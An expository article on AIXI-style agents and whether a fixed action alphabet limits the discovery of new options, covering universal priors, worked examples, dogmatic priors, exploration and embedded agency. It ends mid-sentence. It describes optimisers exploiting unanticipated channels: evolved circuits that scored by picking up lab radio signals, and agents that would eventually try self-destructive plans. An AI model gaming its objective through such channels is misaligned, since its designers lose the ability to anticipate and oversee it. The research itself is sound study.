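# Fixed action sets in AIXI-style agents and the discovery of new options

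## What is AIXI, and where does its set of actions come from?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It starts with no knowledge of the world, receives observations and rewards, and chooses its actions to maximize the total reward it expects over its lifetime. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines two older ideas, Ray Solomonoff's universal method for predicting sequences and the rule from decision theory that an agent should take the action with the highest expected payoff. Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* developed the theory at length. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents it for students and covers the progress of the following twenty years.

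No algorithm can compute AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as a yardstick instead of running it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the theoretical upper end of machine intelligence, in the sense that no other agent can expect more reward when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

AIXI has to learn almost everything about its situation, including what its observations mean, what earns reward and what each of its actions does. But whoever sets up the model chooses the list of actions before the first step, and nothing that happens later adds to it. So what such an agent can find out about its own options depends a good deal on how the formalism treats actions.

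### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent and its environment interact in numbered steps. At step $t$ the agent outputs an action $a_t$, which is one symbol from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ called the action alphabet. The environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history.

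*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share two tapes. At each step, the agent writes an action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads the percept. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other cannot read or alter, so the agent and environment can interact only through symbols on the shared tapes.

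In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran computable relatives of AIXI in a grid of tiles. Their agent has five actions: moving in each of four directions and standing still. Its four-bit observation shows only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall, and on certain tiles it gains 100 points with some fixed probability. Those tiles look like empty ones, so the agent has to find them by stepping on them. The experimenters chose the five actions, and the agent is uncertain only about the grid.

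### Predicting without acting

Solomonoff's theory concerns a simpler task, in which the learner predicts but takes no actions. It sees a sequence of bits one at a time and gives a probability for the next bit. A Bayesian learner does this with a list of hypotheses about the source of the sequence. It gives each hypothesis a weight, raises the weights of those that predicted well, and takes a weighted average of all the predictions. The hard part is deciding which hypotheses to include and what weights to start with.

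Solomonoff's answer was to put every computable hypothesis on the list and let simplicity set the weights. Take a universal machine $U$, one that can run any program. The prior probability of a string $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula adds up the weights of all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, where each program's weight is one half to the power of its length in bits. A ten-bit program contributes about one thousandth and a twenty-bit program about one millionth. The sum is also the chance that $U$ would print something beginning with $x$ if each bit of its program were chosen by a coin flip.

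If some computable probability rule generates the bits, the predictions of $M$ converge to the true probabilities. In deriving this result, Hutter gives Solomonoff's bound on the prediction errors. The expected squared errors, summed over the infinite future, are at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true rule, plus a constant.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that any predictor this general must be incomputable. Suppose a computable predictor converged on every computable sequence. Then one could run it at each step and choose a next bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. Sterkenburg adds that reliability on computable sources is itself an assumption about the world, however general. "Universal"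 here always means universal relative to a class of hypotheses.

### From predicting to acting

An agent needs more than a forecast of what will happen. It needs to know what would happen if it did one thing or another. AIXI's hypotheses are therefore environments, rules that give the probability of percepts for any sequence of actions:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

This is the probability that environment $\nu$ assigns to the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The percepts up to step $t$ cannot depend on actions after $t$, so causes come before effects. The rule is otherwise very permissive, and a percept may depend on an action the agent took a million steps earlier.

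The universal mixture $\xi$ does for environments what $M$ does for sequences:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. The formula calculates how likely these percepts are, given these actions, by averaging the probabilities from every environment on the list, with more weight on simpler environments. The list contains all lower semicomputable environments, which are those whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, though there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is at any point.

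AIXI then plans up to a last step $m$:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts. For each action available now, the agent considers every percept that might follow. After each percept, it assumes it will take the best next action, considers every percept that might follow that action, and so on to the end. It weights the total reward of each possible future by the probability that the mixture gives to the percepts, and outputs the action with the highest average. Every "max" in the formula ranges over the same set, $\mathcal{A}$.

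### Two buttons, two steps

Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right, and presses one of them at each of two steps. After each press it receives either a coin, worth a reward of 1, or nothing. It considers only two environments, with weights chosen here for easy arithmetic.

| | Weight | Chance of a coin after left | Chance of a coin after right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
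| Environment 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mixture at step 1 | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The bottom row is the weighted average. For the right button it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. An agent that looked one step ahead would press left.

Looking two steps ahead changes the agent's first choice from left to right. If it presses left first, it learns nothing, since a coin is equally likely in both environments. The weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, left is again the better choice, and the expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. If it presses right first, a coin appears with probability 0.4. That coin rules out environment 1, so the agent presses right again and ends with 2. With probability 0.6 nothing appears, which rules out environment 2. The agent then presses left and expects 0.5. The expected total from pressing right first is therefore 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

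So the agent begins with the button that looks worse for the moment, because it can learn from the result which world it is in. It does this without an added bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues point out, exploration in AIXI comes from the planning itself, whenever information is worth the reward given up to get it.

For each button, the table's probabilities of a coin and of nothing add up to 1, but the table gives no probability that the agent will press either button. Over two steps there are sixteen possible histories, and the mixture's values for them add up to 4, one unit for each of the four possible sequences of button presses. The mixture is therefore not a probability distribution over histories, which would have to add up to 1.

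*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the general point that an environment is "not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts". Actions appear only to the right of the double bar, as conditions. The universal mixture predicts the percepts that follow an action, but it assigns no probability to the action itself, which is selected by the maximisation. Pressing a button is therefore not evidence, and the mixture's weights change only when the percept arrives.

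AIXI's universal mixture predicts the world's responses to actions but not the actions themselves. This is a design choice, and others have chosen differently. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) places a universal mixture over complete histories, including actions, but in that model, as in AIXI, beliefs change only through the world's responses.

### The alphabet as a parameter

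Hutter calls AIXI parameter-free, which is nearly right with respect to the environment. But Hutter also notes that the definition still depends on the universal machine, the planning horizon, and the sets of possible percepts and actions. The action set has to be finite because an infinite set may have no best action. For example, if action number $n$ had an expected reward of $1 - 1/n$, each action would be worse than the next, so no action would have the highest expected reward. Hutter writes that the natural numbers would be the ideal alphabet if someone first showed that the maxima exist.

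Hutter did not expect the choice of alphabet to matter much, provided that it is simple and large. He suggested an alphabet on the scale of all strings of 2<sup>16</sup> bits, enough for the agent to output an image on a monitor. The agent's lifetime of about 2<sup>32</sup> steps is far too short for it to try every output even once. Large enough spaces, in Hutter's words, "serve every need", because a program can always translate them into whatever form a task requires. The agent then has more to learn. For example, to play noughts and crosses through a camera and a monitor, it must first learn to see and to draw.

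A fixed alphabet of actions can support a vast range of behaviour, much as a fixed set of letters supports any number of books, because a symbol in $\mathcal{A}$ has no built-in meaning. The agent has to learn what "left" does in the example, just as it would have to learn what a particular image on the monitor does to the people who see it. The alphabet does, however, fix the places where the agent's choices enter the world.

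### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. A Cartesian agent is separate from its environment and connected to it only by an input channel and an output channel. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy, although its actions adapt to what it perceives. Such an agent is usually compared to someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Embedded Agents*, call the player Alexei, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents like Alexei and AIXI as having "only set interactions" with their environments. An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it acts on.

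The comparison fits the action alphabet well, because a player can discover that a certain sequence of button presses opens a hidden door but can't add a button to the controller by playing. However, it makes AIXI seem less limited than it is. A human player also has hands, and can put the controller down and pull the plug out of the wall, while AIXI's model of its situation includes only the controller.

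Genewein and colleagues give a different reason why AIXI cannot consider itself part of its environment. AIXI considers only computable environments, and it is not itself computable, so none of those environments contains it. This problem is separate from the fixed interface. The grid agents of Aslanides and colleagues are computable and run on ordinary computers, yet their five actions are as fixed as AIXI's. Making the agent computable, or enlarging the class of environments to include agents like AIXI, would still leave the interface fixed.

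### Not knowing which, and not having the thought

The button example involves two kinds of doubt. The first is noise. In both environments the left button gives a reward half the time, and learning can't make any single press more predictable. The second is uncertainty about whether the right button gives a reward. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but a single press of that button will tell it. Aslanides and colleagues separate the two in the mixture formula, where the weights $w_\nu$ represent the uncertainty and the probabilities inside each $\nu$ represent the noise.

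Unlike uncertainty, unawareness means having no representation of a possibility at all, rather than giving it a low probability. For example, a driver may think that the bridge is probably closed and have never heard of the ferry. That driver is uncertain about the bridge but unaware of the ferry, and will not plan a route that uses the ferry, however carefully they weigh whether the bridge is open. Decision theorists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to represent a possibility that one could not represent before.

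AIXI has almost no unawareness about percepts. One of the environments in its mixture produces percepts purely at random. This environment has positive weight and gives every finite sequence of percepts a positive probability, so the mixture does too. AIXI learns by shifting weight among hypotheses that were there from the start. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes this as eliminating candidate programs once they conflict with the history.

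For the agent with two buttons, the agent's probability of getting a coin after pressing a middle button is undefined, rather than zero or very small, because each environment is a function defined only for left and right. The maximisation also considers only those two actions.

AIXI can still represent a middle button as an object, because an environment is a program, and a program can describe a world in which the button exists and somebody else presses it. AIXI can give such a world a weight, predict what the button does when others use it, and read a message announcing its installation. But it can't represent "I press the middle button" as one of its own actions.

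### Three meanings of "a new option"

The phrase "a new option" covers cases that the formalism treats in quite different ways.

A new plan is a sequence of existing action symbols whose useful effect the agent had not yet learned. For example, the agent might learn that left, right, right, left opens a drawer full of coins, or that some pattern of presses persuades a bystander to press the middle button for it. Each symbol was in the alphabet from the beginning, and the agent learns a fact about the environment.

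An off-channel influence is an effect of the agent on the world that does not depend on which symbol it outputs. A real machine that computes which button to press also draws current and gives off heat, and a long calculation gives off more heat than a short one. In every environment, the percept probabilities $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ depend on the agent only through the symbols it outputs, so they are the same for two agents that output the same symbols after very different calculations.

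A new symbol enlarges the alphabet itself. If an engineer wires up the middle button, the agent's output can take a third value. The old environments do not define what happens when the agent outputs that value, and the old maximisation does not include it.

One broad claim about AIXI is that its prior over observations, however complete, cannot represent the discovery of an unanticipated option. The claim's meaning depends on the kind of option. For a new plan, it means that there is some useful sequence of old symbols that none of AIXI's environments can describe, or at least that AIXI cannot learn. For off-channel influence, the question is whether an agent can learn about and use an effect that its model does not connect with anything it chooses. For a new symbol, the claim means that no amount of evidence about percepts can fill in entries for a symbol the table never included.

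## Can AIXI find new plans with the actions it already has?

An agent with two actions can produce $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 different action sequences over twenty steps. It has far more policies, because a policy can make each action depend on what the agent has seen so far. If one of two percepts follows each action, there are 1,048,575 possible situations in which the agent must choose, so it has $2^{1{,}048{,}575}$ deterministic policies.

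These numbers support a strong reply to the claim that AIXI cannot discover unanticipated options. Most of what people call new actions are new arrangements of old ones. Someone learning to drive, for example, combines movements they could already make. Two keys are enough to type any computer program if every eight presses stand for one character. If the keys control motors, a long enough string of presses can build a tool. The agent may even be able to press the missing middle button, because the left and right buttons might steer a robot arm that can press it. This would have the same effect as pressing the button directly but take some extra steps.

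AIXI's universal mixture covers new plans made from existing actions from the start. For any string of actions, and any effect on the agent's percepts that a program can compute from that string, the mixture includes an environment with positive weight in which the string has that effect. AIXI may therefore consider an option very improbable, but it is never unaware of it. This argument covers only effects that depend on which symbols the agent outputs, so it excludes effects such as the heat from the agent's computation.

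### A terminal with a hidden arm

Suppose an agent sits at a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1. Pressing 0 earns 1 point and pressing 1 earns nothing. If the last eight presses were 01101001, a robot arm switches on permanently, and the keys then steer it. For simplicity, assume an agent with the arm earns 3 points at every step. The agent doesn't know whether the arm exists or which of the 256 eight-key strings would start it.

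For each string $s$, the mixture contains an environment $\nu_s$ that gives a reward of 1 for a 0 and nothing for a 1 until the last eight actions spell $s$, and a reward of 3 at every step after that. The programs for these environments differ only in the eight bits that spell out the string, which divide each program's weight by 256. A few regular strings, such as 00000000, have shorter descriptions and so get somewhat more weight. A string of twenty actions would take twenty bits and divide the weight by about a million, but the weight never reaches zero, however long the string.

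If we leave out all other environments, give the one without an arm a weight of 0.9, and split the remaining 0.1 equally among the 256 with an arm, each of those gets about 0.0004. While the agent presses only 0, it learns almost nothing about the arm, because every environment except the one for 00000000 predicts the same percepts. Typing a wrong string rules out one environment and barely changes the other weights.

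A message on the screen can do much more. Suppose that a terminal with an arm displays the correct string with probability 1/2, and that a terminal without one displays a random string with probability 1/20. The agent now sees 01101001 on the screen. The environments for the other 255 strings drop out, because none of them would have displayed this one. The probability that the string works is then

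$$\frac{\frac{0.1}{256}\times 0.5}{\frac{0.1}{256}\times 0.5+0.9\times\frac{0.05}{256}}\approx 0.53$$

So one message raises the probability from 0.04% to 53%, without adding anything to the list of environments.

Whether to type the string depends on how much time is left. The string contains four 1s, so typing it costs 4 points. If it works, the agent gains 2 extra points at each of the remaining steps. With $N$ steps left and a probability $p$ of success, trying pays when

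$$2p\,(N-8) > 4$$

With 100 steps left, any probability above about 2.2% makes trying the string worthwhile. After the message, the agent expects about 193 points from trying the string and 100 from ignoring it. Without the message, trying the string would be worthwhile only with more than about 5,100 steps left.

A systematic search loses far fewer points than that figure suggests. A well-chosen sequence of 263 presses contains all 256 eight-key strings, because every press after the seventh completes a new one. About half of the presses are 1s, so the agent loses about half a point per new string. Even without a message, the full search earns more than steady work if the agent has more than roughly 750 steps left.

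Reinforcement learning researchers use a harsher version of this problem as a standard hard case. In the "combination lock" of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last correct action. The chance of finding the whole sequence by acting at random shrinks exponentially with its length, but a learner that notices where it failed can find the actions one at a time. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the problem back at least to Koenig and Simmons, and *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) still builds its lower bounds on a lock of this kind. Unlike this lock, the terminal gives no sign of partial success, so without a hint even AIXI has to search, and its prior helps only by making it start with the simpler strings.

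### Replacing many actions by two

In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed and Hutter (2020) replaced a large set of actions with two symbols by encoding each action as a string of $d$ binary choices. For 256 actions, $d$ is 8. A buffer between the agent and the environment collects the bits. After each of the first seven, it repeats the last observation with a reward of zero. After the eighth, it decodes the string, passes the action to the environment and returns the real percept. If the number of actions is not a power of two, duplicates of existing actions fill the gaps.

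The recoded agent also needs a different discount factor. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much if it comes one step later. The recoded agent takes $d$ steps for each step of the original agent, so it must use the discount factor $\lambda = \gamma^{1/d}$ to value the future in the same way.

Majeed and Hutter then proved how the values of partial strings relate to the values of the original actions. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. The value of having chosen the first $i$ bits is

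$$\breve{Q}^*(h,x_1\dots x_i)=\gamma^{(d-i)/d}\,\max_{a\,:\,\text{code begins }x_1\dots x_i}Q^*(h,a)$$

So the first bit picks the half of the action set that contains the best action, the second bit picks the right quarter, and so on. At the last bit, the values in the two problems are equal, so a policy within $\lambda^{d-1}\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the recoded problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the original. If the original environment is Markov, meaning that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, the recoded one can be too, but only if the buffer shows the agent the bits it has already chosen.

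Recoding has its largest effect on the memory that a practical agent needs. No complete history ever repeats, so such an agent has to group histories into states. A method of Hutter's called extreme state aggregation groups two histories together if every action has nearly the same optimal value after both. For rewards between 0 and 1, a number of states that is the same for all environments is then enough for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first bound below applies to the original actions and the second to the recoded ones:

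$$|\mathcal{S}|\le\left(\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}\qquad\qquad|\mathcal{S}|\le\left(\frac{2}{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(1+\frac{d}{1-\gamma}\right)^{6}$$

The number of actions is an exponent in the first bound. It affects the second only through $d$, the number of bits for each action, which grows logarithmically with the number of actions. The table shows a worked example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

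| | 256 actions | Recoded as bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at each step | 256 | 2 |
| Steps for each original action | 1 | 8 |
| Discount factor for each step | 0.9 | about 0.987 |
| Upper bound on the number of states | about 10<sup>1101</sup> | about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

The second bound is still enormous for any reasonable choice of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, as Majeed and Hutter warn. Recoding doesn't make exhaustive planning easier either. Looking ten actions ahead now means looking eighty bits ahead, and there are $2^{80}$ strings to consider in both cases.

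Catt, Hutter and Veness (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation*, note that for this reason plain binary recoding often brings no benefit, so they give likely actions shorter codes. They trained a model on grandmaster chess games and used it to decode bits into moves. Four sensible moves in a well-known opening took 10 bits in total, compared with 40 for four absurd moves. A planner that looks a fixed number of bits ahead therefore searches more moves ahead along sensible lines of play. The same two symbols can also encode moves in quite different games, if the decoder can infer from the history which game is in progress.

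These results support the reply, with two qualifications. First, Majeed and Hutter's equivalence holds between one environment and its recoded version. It does not make AIXI with two symbols behave like AIXI with 256, because the two agents start with different priors and may explore differently. Second, although Majeed and Hutter write that an agent with recoded histories "would not be aware of" the original action set, the decoder still depends on that set, and the agent can find only the actions that some string of bits decodes to.

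### Representing an option without trying it

AIXI can give the eight-key string a positive weight and still never type it. The weights in the universal mixture depend on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this choice to construct an extreme case, the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows an arbitrary policy because it expects a bad outcome if it deviates.

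Their theorem applies to any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$. It assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite sum. Let $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ be the discounted future reward that $\xi$ predicts for following $\pi$ after history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ under which the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one after every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and has $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$.

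The proof adds one environment, $\nu$, with a large weight. This environment behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it pays nothing forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts, so the probability of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ has value 0 if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. This is less than $\varepsilon$, while the value of following $\pi$ is greater than $\varepsilon$.

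At the terminal, let $\pi$ be the policy of always pressing 0, and divide all rewards by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned the reward for pressing 0, it expects about 1/3 from this policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, pressing 1 even once is worth at most about 0.09. The agent will therefore never start the arm, even though every hypothesis about the arm still has a positive weight in the mixture. The message on the screen doesn't help, because $\nu$ predicts it as well as $\xi$ does.

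Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind such priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, with little extra code. The dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The extra code the ordinary machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one grows with the length of the policy's description, so a simple dogma such as "always press 0" adds little. Leaving irreversible disasters out of the hypotheses protects the agent more reliably. If the agent considers only Markov environments in which it can always get back to any state, and its planning horizon grows without limit, its behaviour approaches the optimum.

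AIXI can also miss options under milder priors. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) credits Laurent Orseau with the key step of showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. This refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI's average performance would approach the optimum in every computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the negative result to every prior with positive weights.

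In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example that does not rely on a dogmatic prior. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The prior probability that it gives 0 forever is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it gives 0 forever has risen to 102/103. Further trials are no longer worth the lost reward, so the agent would never find out that the action starts giving 1 at step 150.

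Other designs force more exploration. An agent that uses Thompson sampling, for example, picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions this as a remedy for bad priors.

But the remedy is dangerous, so a guarantee of finding every plan is not obviously desirable. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that are sure to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, and assumed that the true environment offers no way to get nearly perfect rewards forever. They proved that such an agent carries out every computable plan repeatedly, in any kind of situation that recurs often enough. If it gave up on a plan, it would be ignoring a computable environment in which one more attempt leads to perfect rewards. The agent would therefore eventually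 type all 256 strings, including any that wipes the terminal's memory. They conclude that it will eventually destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, and they call AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable.

### Plans that a bounded agent overlooks

AIXI works out what every string is worth, including the ones it doesn't type. No real machine can do this. With two keys and two possible percepts at each step, there are about a trillion possible histories of twenty steps. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that, unless its definition is changed, AIXI is not limit computable, meaning that no program can make successive guesses that always eventually settle on the right answer. A version that accepts slightly less than the best value is limit computable, but there is no general way to tell when its guesses have settled. Any agent that runs on a real computer has to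 take shortcuts, such as planning fewer steps ahead.

A planning shortcut can make an agent miss a plan even when it has all the information it needs. A planner that looks five steps ahead will not type 01101001, even if it is certain that the string starts the arm, because the extra reward begins at the ninth step and the only effect on reward within five steps is the penalty for pressing 1.

Or suppose the screen shows a riddle: the code is 3 × 5 × 7 in binary. The answer is 105, or 01101001. AIXI needs no time to solve this, because the environments in which the riddle is true are programs that do the arithmetic, and its formula uses their results for every string. A bounded agent has to do the multiplication itself, and may work on something else instead. If the riddle asked for the factors of a number with several hundred digits, the agent might understand the question and still have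 no practical way to answer it.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish three senses of being unaware of something: not attending to it, lacking the concepts to think of it, and being unable to process it. A bounded agent at the terminal may overlook a plan because it isn't attending to it or can't process it, but it has the concepts, since the plan consists of keys it already uses. The driver who had never heard of the ferry lacked the concept, which *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* calls a lack of awareness. An observer can mistake an overlooked plan for a missing concept, since in both cases the agent leaves a good option unused. One way to tell them apart is to give the agent more computing time but no new percepts, which may let it find an overlooked plan but not an action missing from its alphabet.

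Chess players still find strong new ideas in old openings, even though the rules have hardly changed for centuries. They do this without new kinds of moves or new knowledge of the rules. An AIXI agent that had learned the rules would have taken those ideas into account from its first move. AIXI therefore models how an agent finds options by gathering evidence, but not how it finds them by thinking. When a real agent's plan surprises its designers, the surprise alone is not evidence that its action alphabet was too small.

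## Which effects of an agent do not pass through its actions?

More computing time can improve a real agent's plans, but it also makes the machine give off more heat, even if the agent ends up pressing the same key. This heat does not pass through the agent's actions, yet somebody with a thermometer could notice it and respond. If the response affects the agent's reward, the agent would benefit from choosing how much it computes as well as which key it presses, but AIXI can choose only the key.

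The contents of a machine's memory are another off-channel influence, if others can read them.

### An agent made of parts

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. For Alexei, the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels, so he can compare what different presses would produce. Emmy's environment already contains her, and her decisions are facts about it, so she has no function to feed her actions into. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* describes an embedded agent's environment as "not of type 'function'".

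Such an agent also lacks well-defined input and output channels. A designer may call the voltage on a robot's motor wire its output and the warmth of its processor a by-product, but there is no such distinction in physics, and either can affect what happens next.

The boundary is even less clear when an agent has copies. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, so they always make the same decision. Each robot could count the other's move as a consequence of its own decision or treat it as outside its control. *Embedded Agency* leaves open which is right, since the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent. AIXI's formalism fixes that boundary in advance.

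### A circuit that became a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a hardware experiment in which an unplanned channel appeared. The experiment used artificial evolution to try to produce oscillators, which are circuits whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell allowed only ten transistors, joined by programmable switches on a circuit board. A computer generated wirings, tested each one on the physical board, and bred new wirings from the best.

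The score rewarded a strong output signal and added points for a steady frequency near the target. Transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell had to reward strength even when the signal was pure noise. Otherwise evolution would have had no partial successes to select.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. These waves were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial. The experimenters gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or less, to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, but they had no similar rule to exclude signals from the PCs.

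The circuits also used other equipment in the room. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because it gave them a path to ground. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly produce a new sensor like this. Whoever writes the simulation has to decide which stimuli can change the circuit's state and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. AIXI's designer makes a similar decision by fixing the sets of actions and percepts.

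The radio waves were an unplanned input to the circuit and an off-channel influence of the PCs, which emitted them whatever their programs displayed on the screen. Evolution found this channel by testing physical devices, which doesn't require a list of the ways a device can interact with its surroundings. No circuit modeled the channel or chose to use it. An agent that chooses by comparing predicted futures can consider only the effects its model connects with its choices. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, cites the radio as a warning that a powerful search may find strategies its designers never considered.

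### A trade that depends on the agent's program

Nate Soares also devised two games in which off-channel influence defeats AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI. The games use AIXItl because no computer can run AIXI itself. AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that choose each action within $t$ computing steps. It accepts a program only if it finds a proof of limited length that the program never overestimates its expected reward. At each turn, AIXItl runs all the accepted programs and outputs the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program it could accept. Hutter's proof assumes that the agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and percepts.

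The Precommitment game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which every robot carries a small computer and robots can inspect one another's programs. The game has two cells and lasts five steps. Rob, the robot that the player programs, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Omega, the other robot, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and has shields that Rob cannot break in the time available. The player's score is the total value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end of the fifth step.

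Omega is programmed to trade with Rob. If it finds that Rob is bound to drop the $1 on step 3, it drops the $100 on the same step. Rob can then pick up the $100 on step 4 and carry it home on step 5.

Omega's program is too simple to predict what a huge computer will do, so it checks only the first eight of Rob's registers, the numbered slots that hold Rob's program and data. These must contain, in a fixed layout, a short program that waits, gives the command to drop the cargo, and waits again. Any code may follow. The check never accepts a robot that would have broken the bargain, though it rejects many that would have kept it.

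A short program written for this game can win the $100. It moves Rob to the right cell on step 1, puts the required code in the eight registers in time for the inspection, and then carries out the trade.

AIXItl cannot win, however large $t$ and $l$ are. Its choices go into Rob's output register, which accepts commands such as "move right" and "drop". AIXItl can choose "drop" on step 3, but none of its commands puts the required code into the other registers, which still hold the code for AIXItl. Omega therefore refuses to trade. Even if it plays the game thousands of times, with Rob's memory preserved between rounds, AIXItl never scores more than $1, which it gets by going home with its own cargo.

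In AIXI's defence, the agent would notice its mistake, because its learning rule discards every hypothesis that wrongly predicts a trade. But the surviving hypotheses would correctly predict that none of its outputs leads to a trade. Since Rob can read Omega's program, AIXItl could learn which registers Omega accepts and predict that a robot with those registers would get the $100, but it still couldn't give Rob those registers.

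### A player that reacts to heat

The HeatingUp game requires no access to anyone's program. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The table gives Rob's payoff first and Omega's second.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob has to do a long calculation to find out how to exploit, and the calculation heats the machine. Omega measures Rob's temperature, and its program defects if and only if Rob heats up. Rob therefore cannot get the payoff of 3. The best Rob can do is cooperate without a long calculation, which earns 2.

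AIXItl earns 1 point per round because it does a long calculation whichever action it outputs. Even if programs are limited to 100 bits, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> candidates. Over 100 rounds, AIXItl collects 100 points, while a trivial program that always cooperates collects 200.

To see where the lost points go, let $a$ be Rob's action and $c$ the amount of computing, which is either low or high. Rob's payoff $u(a,c)$ is 2 for cooperating with low computing, and 1 for either action with high computing. Exploiting with low computing is impossible, since Rob wouldn't know how. The first expression below is the best payoff for a player that can choose both $a$ and $c$, and the second is the best for AIXItl:

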